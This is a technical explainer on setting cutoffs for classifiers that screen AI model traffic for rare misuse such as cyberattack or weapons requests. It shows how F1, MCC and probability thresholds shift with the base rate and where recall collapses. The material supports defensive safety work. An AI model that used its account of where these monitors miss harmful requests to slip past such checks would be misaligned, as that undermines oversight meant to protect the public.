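# Choosing cutoffs for classifiers of rare harms: how F1, MCC and cost-based thresholds depend on the base rate

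## Scores, cutoffs and base rates

A misuse classifier is an automated system that scores requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, for harmful use. Companies that run large AI models use these classifiers to find people seeking help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The operator picks a cutoff (or threshold), and the system flags every request whose score reaches it and lets the rest through. A lower cutoff flags more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

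How well a cutoff works in practice depends on how common harmful requests are. The base rate, or prevalence (π), is the share of all requests that are truly harmful. For serious misuse, π is tiny, which makes several of the usual classifier measures hard to interpret. Cutoffs are also hard to interpret because, as π falls, a cutoff can look more lenient even though the system requires far stronger evidence before it flags a request.

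### From a score to an action

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a classifier that detects cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini models. The classifier is a probe, a small model that reads the internal numerical state the large model already computes while processing a prompt. It outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number exceeds a threshold τ, the system can run a countermeasure instead of simply continuing its answer.

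Some classifiers return a yes or no instead of a score, so they have no cutoff to set. The same team also prompted full language models to judge each request this way. Running a language model on every request takes a lot of compute, so the team combined one with the probe in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe alone clears requests that score at or below the lower threshold and flags those at or above the upper one, and the language model decides the cases in between.

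*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version of a cascade, in which a probe scores the whole exchange while the model is still writing. A high probe score sends the exchange to a second classifier that needs more computing, rather than triggering a refusal, and a weighted combination of both scores determines the outcome. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%. The probe's cutoff can be that loose because a false alarm at this stage only uses some extra computing.

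A system can respond to a flagged request in ways other than refusing it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* adds that the user sees a notice of the switch, and that the weaker model's own safety checks may block the request again. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead.

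OpenAI also applies thresholds to a customer's activity over time. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may limit a customer's access to its strongest cyber models while it reviews suspicious activity, and requests then return an error. If the customer gives each end user an identifier, OpenAI can restrict a single user, after human review and warnings. *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards on OpenAI's Astra model will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

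Such mistakes are hard to avoid because harmful and harmless requests look alike. Kramár and colleagues note that malicious cyber prompts closely resemble ordinary defensive security work, and in biology, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. The two groups' scores therefore overlap, and every cutoff in the overlap produces both false positives (benign requests that the system flags) and false negatives (harmful requests that it misses).

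### An example with ten million requests

In this example, 100 of ten million requests are harmful, so the base rate π is 1 in 100,000. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for benign requests and 3 for harmful ones. The scale is arbitrary, like the raw output of a probe before a final step maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

This is a good classifier by the usual standards, since a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one about 98% of the time. The example uses normal curves so that a reader can check every number. Real scores will not follow such tidy curves, especially when people rewrite their requests to get past the classifier.

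Now set the cutoff at 3.09, the score that 0.1% of benign requests reach. The figure is realistic: Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Just under half of the harmful scores lie above 3.09. The expected counts are:

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 46 (true positives, TP) | 10,000 (false positives, FP) | 10,046 |
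| Not flagged | 54 (false negatives, FN) | 9,989,900 (true negatives, TN) | 9,989,954 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The 46 is an average, and the actual count would vary by about five either way between batches of traffic just by chance. All the standard measures are calculated from these four cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (true positive rate, sensitivity) | share of harmful requests that the system flags | TP/(TP+FN) | 46% |
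| False positive rate | share of benign requests that the system flags | FP/(FP+TN) | 0.1% |
| Precision | share of flagged requests that are truly harmful | TP/(TP+FP) | 0.46% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN) | 0.009 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | correlation between true label and decision | (TP×TN − FP×FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)] | 0.046 |
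| Accuracy | share of all decisions that are right | (TP+TN)/(TP+FP+FN+TN) | 99.9% |

Even with a false positive rate of only 0.1%, the system flags more than 200 benign requests for every harmful one it catches, because benign requests are so much more common.

F1 and MCC each summarize the table in one number. F1 ranges from 0 to 1. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. For values of 46% and 0.46%, the ordinary average is 23%, but F1 is under 1%. F1 doesn't use true negatives, so swapping the labels "harmful" and "benign" changes it. MCC uses all four cells and stays the same after the swap. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means the decisions have no correlation with the truth.

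### Which measures move with the base rate

Recall uses only the harmful column of the table, and the false positive rate uses only the benign column. Doubling the benign traffic doubles both cells of the benign column, so neither rate changes. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) states that, in general, the base rate affects precision, which uses both columns, but not recall or the false positive rate.

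With r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the share of traffic that the system flags is q = πr + (1−π)f, and the other measures become

precision = πr / q

F1 = 2πr / (q + π)

MCC = (r − f) × √[π(1−π) / (q(1−q))]

*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives an equivalent formula for F1. Putting the example's recall and false positive rate into these expressions shows what happens when the same classifier, with the same cutoff, meets traffic with a different mix:

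| Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 | MCC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 46% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.63 | 0.55 | 73.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 46% | 0.1% | 82% | 0.59 | 0.62 | 99.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 46% | 0.1% | 32% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 46% | 0.1% | 0.46% | 0.009 | 0.046 | 99.9% |

As harm becomes rarer, precision and F1 keep falling, while MCC rises slightly before it falls. Once false positives far outnumber true positives, making harm ten times rarer cuts precision and F1 about tenfold but MCC only about threefold, because MCC shrinks with the square root of the base rate π. The same classifier can therefore have an F1 of 0.63 on a test set that is half harmful and 0.009 on live traffic. Its MCC can also differ between the two.

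Some summary measures don't depend on the base rate π because they are calculated only from recall and the false positive rate. Examples in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) are informedness, which is recall minus the false positive rate, and balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of benign requests let through.

All of this assumes that only the proportion of harmful requests changes, and that harmful requests score as they did before. This assumption can fail. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and a shift of that kind changes recall and the false positive rate themselves.

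Accuracy is the most familiar measure and the least useful for rare harms, because it counts all errors equally and nearly all the requests a system could get wrong are benign. A system that flags nothing makes 100 errors in ten million requests, so it is 99.999% accurate. The cutoff at 3.09 catches 46 harmful requests but makes 10,054 errors, which lowers accuracy to 99.9%. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that was about 75% accurate on a dataset of 679 lung nodules, roughly half of them malignant. In a population where one nodule in a hundred is malignant, the network would send almost one person in four for further examination, while a rule that calls every nodule benign would be 99% accurate.

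### Calibration and Bayes' rule

A score is a calibrated probability if it equals the frequency of harm among the requests that receive it. For example, one in five requests scored 0.2 should be harmful. A classifier that outputs scores between 0 and 1 can rank requests very well even if those scores are far too high or too low to be calibrated probabilities. Scores that are calibrated on one mix of traffic also may not be calibrated on another.

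Bayes' rule supplies the correction. Consider all requests with some particular score s. The harmful ones make up a share of traffic proportional to π times the frequency of s among harmful requests, and the benign ones a share proportional to (1−π) times the frequency of s among benign requests. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of harm:

odds of harm after seeing the score = likelihood ratio × π/(1−π)

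The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the score is among harmful requests than benign ones. It measures the evidence in the score alone, and the base rate enters only through the second factor. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) uses the same identity to link calibrated scores to the base rate.

The correction can be large. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, and a request scores 0.99. That score means odds of 99 to 1, and because the base-rate odds in the test set are 1, the likelihood ratio is also 99. In traffic where one request in 100,000 is harmful, a likelihood ratio of 99 gives odds of about 0.001, so the request has about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, rather than 99%.

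### Two ways to state a cutoff

An operator can therefore state a cutoff as a calibrated probability of harm, p, or as a likelihood ratio, δ. Setting the odds at the cutoff to p/(1−p) and rearranging Bayes' rule gives the conversion:

δ = [(1−π)/π] × [p/(1−p)]

This works for any score whose likelihood ratio rises with the score, because a cutoff on the score then selects the same requests as a cutoff on the strength of the evidence. In the running example, the likelihood ratio at score s is e^(3s − 4.5), which rises with s. At the cutoff of 3.09 it is about 118. Multiplying by the base-rate odds of 1 to 99,999 gives a probability of about 0.12%.

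That 0.12% is the chance of harm for a request that just reaches the cutoff. Precision is higher, at 0.46%, because it averages over every request above the cutoff, including the few with very high scores. Confusing the two leads to wrong cutoffs, because moving a cutoff slightly changes the decision only for requests with scores close to it.

Much software sets p at 0.5 by default. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, calls this default far from ideal for most uses. With calibrated scores, a cutoff of 0.5 maximises accuracy. In the running example, it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99,999 and a score of 5.34. The system would then catch about one harmful request in a hundred and average 99.5 errors, compared with 100 if it flagged nothing. Operators can use other methods, such as maximising F1 or weighing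 the cost of each kind of error, which give very different cutoffs.

A change in π can affect p and δ differently. The table below shows three ways of setting a cutoff as the base rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 while the score distributions stay the same.

| Cutoff as harm gets rarer | Probability cutoff p | Likelihood-ratio cutoff δ | Score cutoff | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator keeps the score cutoff | 54% → 0.12% | 118 → 118 | 3.09 → 3.09 | 46% → 46% |
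| Operator keeps the probability cutoff | 10% → 10% | 11 → 11,111 | 2.30 → 4.61 | 76% → 5% |
| Operator lowers the probability cutoff | 30% → 10% | 42 → 11,111 | 2.75 → 4.61 | 60% → 5% |

If the operator keeps the score cutoff, the system treats every request as before, but the corresponding probability cutoff falls by a factor of more than 400. If the operator keeps the probability cutoff instead, a request needs a thousand times as much evidence against it to reach that cutoff.

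The bottom row is the easiest to misread, because the evidence needed for flagging rises more than 250-fold and recall falls sharply even though the probability cutoff drops from 30% to 10%. Under the conversion formula, δ rises whenever the odds at the cutoff, p/(1−p), fall by a smaller factor than the base-rate odds, π/(1−π). Here the odds at the cutoff fall only about fourfold, while the base-rate odds fall about a thousandfold.

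## If the cutoff is chosen to maximise F1

Many people who build classifiers for rare classes try every possible cutoff on labelled data and keep the one with the highest F1. In the running example, that cutoff is a score of 4.36. The system then flags about 75 of the ten million requests, 9 of them harmful and 66 benign, and F1 is 0.10. At the earlier cutoff of 3.09, it catches 46 harmful requests, but F1 is only 0.009 because there are 10,000 false positives.

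Lipton and colleagues proved that a classifier with no information gets its best F1 by flagging everything. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (Holzmann and Klar, 2024) showed that with an informative classifier, the F1-optimal cutoff can catch almost none of the harmful class once that class is rare enough. Both findings follow from the same formula for the best cutoff, although they seem to contradict each other.

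### The formula for the best cutoff

Lipton and colleagues derive the formula by looking at one thin slice of scores at a time. Suppose the operator has already decided what to do with every request outside the slice, and that those decisions give the counts TP, FP and FN. The slice itself holds h harmful requests and b benign ones. If the system flags the slice, the harmful requests in it become true positives and the benign ones false positives:

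F1 if flagged = 2(TP + h) / [2(TP + h) + FP + b + FN]

If the system lets the slice through, its harmful requests become false negatives, and its benign ones are true negatives, which F1 does not use:

F1 if not flagged = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN + h)

Flagging is at least as good when the first expression is at least as large as the second. Cross-multiplying and cancelling leaves

h/b ≥ TP / (TP + FP + FN + h)

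As the slice gets thinner, the h on the right becomes negligible and h/b becomes the odds of harm at that particular score. The best classifier has to pass this test at every score, so it flags a request when

odds of harm ≥ TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where the counts are those of the best classifier itself. The quantity on the right is the Jaccard index, written J: the number of requests that are both harmful and flagged, divided by the number that are either. J equals F1/(2 − F1), so it rises and falls with F1, and a cutoff that maximises one also maximises the other.

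If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the cutoff that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. This is because odds of J correspond to a probability of J/(1 + J), which equals TP/(2TP + FP + FN), or half of F1.

F1 is twice the number of harmful requests flagged, divided by the number of flagged requests plus the total number of harmful requests. That total doesn't depend on the cutoff, so flagging one more request with probability p of being harmful adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator. A fraction goes up when the ratio of the two additions is larger than the fraction, so the extra flag raises F1 only if 2p is more than the current F1.

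The running example is consistent with this result. At the best cutoff, the expected counts are 8.75 true positives, 66.1 false positives and 91.25 false negatives, so J is 8.75/166.1, or 0.053. Odds of 0.053 correspond to a probability of 0.05, which is half of the F1 of 0.10. The likelihood ratio at a score of 4.36 is about 5,300, and multiplying it by the base-rate odds of 1 to 99,999 also gives odds of 0.053.

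Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the best probability cutoff cannot exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only for a perfect classifier. The common software default of 0.5 is therefore too high to maximise F1 for an imperfect classifier with calibrated scores.

### Finding the cutoff

The formula is circular, because the cutoff depends on the best F1 and the best F1 depends on the cutoff. Chzhen (2019), in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*, gives an equation that breaks the circle. Write η for a request's calibrated probability of harm and θ for the cutoff. Then θ is the only solution of

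θ × π = average over all requests of (η − θ), counting negative values as zero

The left side rises with θ and the right side falls, so a computer can find where they cross by repeatedly halving an interval. We can check that θ = 0.05 is the crossing in the running example by multiplying both sides by ten million. The left side is then 5. On the right, the 75 flagged requests are expected to include 8.75 harmful ones, and subtracting 0.05 for each of the 75 also leaves 5.

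This equation uses probabilities but no labels, so an operator could solve it on unlabelled traffic, provided the probabilities are calibrated for that traffic. Calibration matters a great deal when harm is rare. Chzhen bounds the error in θ by the area between the estimated and true cumulative curves of η, divided by π. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, an area of one millionth allows an error of 0.1, which is twice the correct cutoff. The real error may be much smaller than this upper bound, but the bound does not rule out a large error at such base rates.

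### Giving recall more weight

F-beta is a version of F1 that treats recall as β times as important as precision:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / (number flagged + β² × number harmful)

One more flag now adds (1 + β²)p to the numerator on average, and still adds 1 to the denominator. The best probability cutoff is therefore the highest achievable Fβ divided by 1 + β², as Chzhen proves for every positive β. This cutoff cannot exceed 1/(1 + β²), which is 0.2 for F2 and 0.8 for F0.5.

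Raising β gives recall more weight, but a modest increase does little when harm is this rare. Holzmann and Klar tabulate the best cutoffs for pairs of normal curves, including a pair three standard deviations apart, as in the running example. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, their cutoffs give a recall of 5% for F0.5, 9% for F1 and 12% for F1.5. The operator would need a β of about 17 to make 3.09 the optimal cutoff, which gives a recall of 46%.

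### Why the rest of the traffic matters

Under the F1 rule, whether a request is flagged depends on the other requests as well as on its own probability of harm. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Optimal Thresholding of Classifiers to Maximize F1 Measure*, the published version of the same work, give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. If no other item in its batch has a higher probability, the best rule flags it. If the batch is large and every other item has a probability of 0.5, flagging those others gives an F1 of about 2/3, so the cutoff is 1/3 and the item is not flagged.

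The effect can be large in misuse traffic. Suppose someone adds 100 crude harmful requests to the running example, all scoring far above any benign request. The best F1 rises from 0.10 to 0.67, which moves the probability cutoff from 0.05 to 0.34 and the score cutoff from 4.36 to 5.11. The system now catches about two of the original 100 harmful requests instead of nine, even though each is exactly as likely to be harmful as before.

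An operator who retunes the cutoff every week to maximise F1 would therefore let more of the subtle misuse through in weeks with a burst of obvious misuse. Lipton and colleagues contrast this with decisions based on fixed costs, where a constant replaces the Jaccard index and the rest of the batch doesn't affect the cutoff.

### A classifier with no information

Now suppose a classifier gives every request the same score. The operator can still choose how many requests to flag, but can only pick them at random. If the system flags c of n requests, about πc of them are harmful, while the traffic as a whole holds πn harmful requests. The expected F1 is

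2πc / (c + πn) = 2π / (1 + πn/c)

A larger c makes πn/c smaller and the whole expression larger, so the maximum is at c = n, where the system flags everything. Random flagging has a precision of π however many requests the system flags, while recall rises with every extra flag, so F1 rises too. This is true at any base rate above zero.

The best F1 in this case is 2π/(1 + π), or 0.00002 at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. The corresponding probability cutoff is half of that, π/(1 + π). Every request has a calibrated probability of exactly π, which is slightly above the cutoff.

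No one would deploy a single classifier with such a low F1, but the problem is easier to miss when a system has many classifiers and its developers look only at an average. Lipton and colleagues came across it while tagging biomedical articles with terms from MeSH, a controlled vocabulary of 26,853 medical subject labels. They represented each title and abstract as counts of words from a 188,923-word vocabulary and trained a linear regression for each label. To save time and limit overfitting, they compressed the training data, which can remove the signal of very rare words. Those words may have been the only useful evidence for some labels.

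They then chose cutoffs to maximise macro F1, the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores. Their system gave several very rare labels to more than a third of the test documents.

| Label | Documents tagged | Best F1 | Probability cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2,346 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Adult | 1,063 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Phosphinic Acids | 1,401 | 0.00015 | 0.00008 |
| Platypus | 980 | 0.00047 | 0.00023 |

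The system tagged more articles with "Phosphinic Acids" than with "Adult", and nearly as many with "Platypus" as with "Adult". In every row the cutoff is half the best F1, as the theorem requires. For the two rare labels, the cutoff was so low that a large share of the documents passed it.

Micro F1 pools the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all labels before calculating a single F1. Maximising it gives every label the same cutoff, equal to half the pooled F1. An uninformative model gives a rare label a probability far below that cutoff, so the system never assigns the label, whereas maximising macro F1 with the same scores would assign it to every item.

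A developer who tunes separate classifiers for dozens of kinds of misuse and reports their average F1 could have the same problem. It would be obvious from the number of flags each classifier raises, but would barely change the average.

### When the scores are informative

The classifier in the running example, by contrast, is good. The table shows its F1-optimal cutoff at five base rates, with the two score distributions held fixed. The likelihood-ratio cutoffs match those Holzmann and Klar calculated for the same pair of curves, and the other columns follow from them.

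| Base rate π | Probability cutoff p | Likelihood-ratio cutoff δ | Score cutoff | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.41 | 6.3 | 2.12 | 81% | 1.7% | 84% | 0.83 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.32 | 46 | 2.77 | 59% | 0.28% | 68% | 0.63 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.21 | 258 | 3.35 | 36% | 0.040% | 47% | 0.41 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11 | 1,240 | 3.88 | 19% | 0.0053% | 26% | 0.22 |
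| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 5,300 | 4.36 | 9% | 0.00066% | 12% | 0.10 |

The probability cutoff is half the best F1, shown in the last column, so the two fall in proportion. From the top row to the bottom, the cutoff drops about eightfold while the base rate drops ten-thousandfold. By the conversion formula, the likelihood-ratio cutoff therefore rises more than 800-fold.

On the classifier's own scale, the score cutoff rises as harmful requests become rarer. When 1 in 10 requests is harmful, the cutoff is well below 3, the average score of a harmful request. By 1 in 1,000 it is above that average, and the system misses most harmful requests. It misses 91% of them at 1 in 100,000 and more than 96% at 1 in a million.

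Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also falls even though the cutoff rises, because harmful requests become rarer faster than a higher cutoff can remove false positives.

The cutoff has to rise so far because the false positive rate must shrink roughly in proportion to π. The denominator of F1 is the number of flagged requests plus the number of harmful ones, so F1 becomes tiny if the system flags many times more requests than there are harmful ones. In all five rows, the best cutoff flags between 72 and 97 requests for every 100 harmful ones. With fixed score curves, the false positive rate can shrink only if the cutoff moves further into the upper tail of the benign scores, where the harmful scores thin out too.

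The same argument works in symbols. With r for recall and f for the false positive rate, converting the odds cutoff J into a likelihood ratio gives

δ = r / [f + π/(1−π)]

Holzmann and Klar reach the same expression by comparing how F1 responds to small changes in the two rates. The ratio r/f is how many times more common a flagged score is among harmful requests than among benign ones. It is an average over all flagged requests, so it is greater than δ, the smallest likelihood ratio among them. If δ stayed fixed while π went to zero, the right side of the equation would approach r/f, which is greater than the left side. The cutoff therefore has to rise until f is small enough for the π term to matter again, so for curves like these δ goes to infinity as π goes to zero.

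Recall does not always approach zero as the base rate falls. If some harmful requests had scores that no benign request reaches, the best rule would flag them at any base rate, and recall would level off at their share of all harmful requests. Recall also falls much more slowly when harmful and benign scores are better separated. In Holzmann and Klar's tables, at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, recall is about 1% when the mean scores are one standard deviation apart, 5% at two, 19% at three and 48% at four.

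How bad this is depends on what happens to flagged requests. If a small team of people reads each one, 75 flags that include 9 harmful requests may be more useful than 10,046 flags that include 46. If a flag only sends the exchange to a second, slower classifier, as in Anthropic's cascade, missing 37 more harmful requests to avoid about 10,000 checks that each take little compute seems like a poor choice. F1 leads to the same cutoff in both situations because its formula doesn't include the consequences of a flag.

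### Simulated and real data

Holzmann and Klar checked the pattern by simulating 100,000 cases with two normally distributed features and lowering the share of positive cases from 30% to 1%. The two classes were the equivalent of two standard deviations apart, closer together than in the running example. At each base rate they fitted a logistic regression and searched a grid of cutoffs for the one that maximised F1.5, which favours recall, or F0.5, which favours precision.

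| Base rate | F1.5: cutoff p | F1.5: δ | F1.5: recall | F0.5: cutoff p | F0.5: δ | F0.5: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.8 | 87% | 0.64 | 4.2 | 61% |
| 10% | 0.21 | 2.3 | 72% | 0.53 | 10 | 45% |
| 5% | 0.18 | 4.1 | 61% | 0.50 | 19 | 32% |
| 2.5% | 0.14 | 6.1 | 53% | 0.36 | 22 | 29% |
| 1% | 0.10 | 11 | 43% | 0.32 | 46 | 18% |

Both measures show the pattern, and a recall-heavy β only delays it. The cutoffs found by grid search are also close to those predicted by the F-beta formula. At a base rate of 1%, the best F1.5 was 0.344, and dividing by 3.25 gives a predicted cutoff of 0.106, while the search found 0.099. For F0.5, the formula predicts 0.306 and the search found 0.318. Small gaps like these are expected in a finite sample because F-beta is almost flat near its peak.

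Holzmann and Klar found the same steep rise in the likelihood-ratio cutoff for F1 with heavy-tailed and skewed distributions as with normal ones. They also used a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom fell seriously behind on their payments. They then lowered the base rate to 1.4% by removing a random four-fifths of the borrowers who had fallen behind. With cutoffs that maximise the Jaccard index, and therefore F1, recall on held-out data fell from 31% to 15% for logistic regression, from 50% to 21% for a random forest and from 49% to 19% for gradient boosting. The probability cutoffs also fell, from 0.22 to 0.13 for the random forest.

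A base rate of 1.4% is manageable for a credit lender. Serious misuse of AI models has base rates hundreds or thousands of times lower. At those rates, the normal-curve calculations suggest a much larger loss of recall, although we shouldn't expect real scores to follow those curves so far into the tails.

### When each failure occurs

The two findings are compatible because they concern different amounts of signal. If every request is flagged, each is either a true positive or a false positive, so the Jaccard index equals π. By the theorem, flagging everything can be optimal only if the odds of harm are at least π for every request, which means a likelihood ratio of at least 1 − π. Whenever this condition holds, flagging everything is optimal, because Chzhen's equation has only one solution.

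This condition becomes harder to meet as harm gets rarer. At a base rate of 1 in 10, flagging everything is optimal as long as no request has a likelihood ratio below 0.9. At 1 in 100,000 the limit is 0.99999, so the F1-optimal rule lets some requests through if any have scores even slightly more typical of benign use than of harmful use.

The next table keeps the base rate at 1 in 100,000 and reduces the separation between the two normal curves step by step. For each separation, it gives the F1-optimal decision and the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random benign one.

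| Distance between the means | Chance of ranking correctly | Share of traffic flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 0.00075% | 9% |
| 1 | 76% | 0.0035% | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | 50.03% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.0001 | 50.003% | 18% | 18% |
| 0.00001 | 50.0003% | 82% | 82% |
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A classifier that ranks a harmful request above a harmless one 53% of the time is almost worthless, yet its F1-optimal cutoff flags only 4 requests in 10,000. The optimal cutoff flags half of the traffic only when the mean scores of harmful and harmless requests are about 0.000025 standard deviations apart, which is two and a half times the base rate π. No ordinary evaluation could distinguish such a classifier from random guessing. For normal score distributions at low base rates, the crossover comes at about this multiple of π, so the rarer the harm, the closer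 the means must be before flagging nearly everything maximises F1.

Recall therefore first falls and then rises as a classifier improves from having no skill. Ranking by recall alone would put the useless classifier in the last row ahead of the good one in the first.

For a deployed misuse classifier with one well-studied category of harm, the realistic danger is losing recall. Flagging everything is a danger mainly for a category whose scores are practically constant. This can happen when the training data had very few examples of the category, or when a processing step removed the relevant features, as may have happened with the platypus.

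### Choosing the cutoff from a small sample

The results so far assume that the score distributions are known exactly. In practice the operator has a labelled sample with few harmful requests, so the cutoff with the highest F1 in the sample can be far above or below the true optimum.

Lipton and colleagues studied samples scored by a classifier with no information, where the best choice for F1 is to flag everything. If the highest-scoring item happens to be positive, flagging that item alone can give a higher F1 in the sample than flagging all of them. They call this a winner's curse, because the cutoff was chosen by luck and does worse on new data. They estimate that this remains a risk until the sample has roughly 1/π² items, where π is the base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, that is ten billion items. They also ran 10,000 simulations at each of several base rates, with a million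 items per run. As the base rate fell, the chosen cutoffs shifted from flagging nearly everything to flagging nearly nothing.

*On the Thresholding Strategy for Infrequent Labels in Multi-label Classification* (Lin and Lin, 2023) describes the opposite error, setting the cutoff too low. F1 is zero whenever the system catches no positive items, so any cutoff that catches even one beats every cutoff that catches none, however many false positives it produces. In one example, from the text dataset Wiki10-31K, the few positive items scored in the middle of the negative ones. The cutoff with the highest F1 was far too low and produced many false positives, for a gain in F1 of only 0.0014.

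Both errors can arise in the running example. A random sample of 100,000 requests contains one harmful request on average. Suppose it contains exactly one, which scores 1.5. About one harmful request in fifteen scores 1.5 or lower. Every cutoff above 1.5 has an F1 of zero, while a cutoff at 1.5 catches the harmful request along with about 6,700 benign ones, for an F1 of 0.0003. The search therefore picks 1.5, and the system flags about 670,000 of the full ten million requests. In a little under a tenth of samples with exactly one harmful request, that request outscores every benign one. The best F1 on the sample is then 1, although the classifier's F1 on live traffic cannot exceed 0.10.

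An older remedy, which Lin and Lin analyse, is to set a minimum F1 in advance. If no cutoff reaches it on the validation data, the operator uses the highest score in those data as the cutoff. Lin and Lin argue that this often works because the highest score usually belongs to a negative item, which puts the cutoff at the top edge of the negative scores. They recommend aiming for that edge directly when positives are scarce, and also suggest smoothing F1 before maximising it. A cutoff at that edge is a way of limiting false alarms, and an operator can estimate the edge from benign traffic, which is plentiful. A larger labelled sample would also help, but only if its mix of harmful and benign items matches live traffic, since a cutoff that maximises F1 on a half-harmful test set is optimal only for that mix.

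## If the cutoff is chosen to maximise MCC or a related metric

Many researchers prefer MCC to F1 for rare classes because MCC uses all four cells of the table. In the running example, MCC is highest at a cutoff of 4.68, which is stricter than the 4.36 that maximises F1. The system then flags about 19 of the ten million requests, 5 of them harmful and 14 benign. MCC is 0.107 at this cutoff, 0.101 at the F1 cutoff and 0.046 at the earlier cutoff of 3.09.

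### Why a cutoff is best for almost any metric

The best rule for F1, and for nearly every other metric, is to flag every request above some probability of harm. Suppose a system flags some requests with a 10% chance of harm and lets through an equal number with a 20% chance. If it swapped the two groups, it would flag as many requests as before, but with more true positives and fewer false positives on average. No sensible metric gets worse when that happens, so the operator can do at least as well by ranking requests by probability and using the metric only to choose the cutoff.

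Koyejo and colleagues proved a version of this in 2014 for a large family of metrics, assuming that the probabilities vary continuously. Singh and Khim removed that assumption in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2022). Their theorem covers every metric that is calculated from the four cells of the confusion matrix and never falls when a wrong prediction becomes right, which includes accuracy, precision, recall, F-beta and MCC. A developer who changes metric can therefore keep the trained classifier and move only the cutoff.

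To find the cutoff, imagine flagging one more thin slice of scores. Recall rises a little, and the share of benign requests let through falls a little. The ratio of those two changes is the likelihood ratio of the slice. Holzmann and Klar show that the best cutoff must satisfy

δ = (metric's gain per unit of benign requests let through) / (metric's gain per unit of recall)

where both gains are measured at the best cutoff itself. *Online Classification with Complex Metrics* (2016) gives the equivalent for a probability cutoff, which is b/(a + b) if one more true positive adds a to the metric and one more true negative adds b. For accuracy a and b are equal, hence the cutoff of 0.5.

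Under Singh and Khim's theorem, the best rule may be to flag a random fraction of the requests that score exactly at the cutoff. This matters for classifiers that give only a few distinct scores, such as a language model that grades each request from 1 to 5, because many requests then sit at the cutoff. If every request has the same score and the metric is true positives multiplied by true negatives, flagging everything or nothing scores zero, while flagging a random half scores more than zero. The G-mean, the square root of the product of recall and the share of benign requests let through, behaves the same way. F1 and MCC do not need the random step, because flagging part of a tied group never scores higher than the better of flagging all of it and flagging none.

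The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a best cutoff exists. The diagnostic odds ratio, a measure from medical testing, multiplies the odds that the system flags a harmful request by the odds that it lets a benign one through. In the running example, it is about 195 at a score of 1.5, 860 at 3.09 and 34,000 at 4.68, and it keeps growing as the cutoff rises. Holzmann and Klar prove that for two normal curves with equal spread, the cutoff at δ = 1 is the worst for this measure.

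### The MCC cutoff

With P for precision and, as before, q for the share of traffic flagged, the formula for MCC becomes

MCC = q(P − π) / √[q(1 − q)π(1 − π)]

Flagging one more slice, with size ε and probability of harm p, adds (p − π)ε to the numerator. As a proportion of the numerator, that is (p − π)ε / [q(P − π)]. The denominator grows by the proportion ε(1 − 2q) / [2q(1 − q)]. MCC rises if the first proportion is larger than the second, so the best probability cutoff is

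p = π + (P − π)(1 − 2q) / [2(1 − q)]

If the system flags only a small share of traffic, the last fraction is close to one half, and the cutoff is about midway between precision and the base rate. In the running example, precision at the best cutoff is 24.7% and the base rate is negligible, so the cutoff should be about half the precision, or 0.124. The likelihood ratio at a score of 4.68 is about 14,100, and this also gives a probability of 0.124 at this base rate.

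We can check the formula on fitted classifiers using Holzmann and Klar's simulation, described earlier for F-beta. With 30% positive cases, their grid search found an MCC cutoff of 0.426, and the formula gives 0.432 from the recall and false positive rate they report. With 1% positive cases, the search found 0.166 and the formula gives about 0.18, using rates rounded to three decimals. The midway shortcut works only in the second case. With 30% positives, the classifier flags 30% of all cases, and the shortcut would give 0.53.

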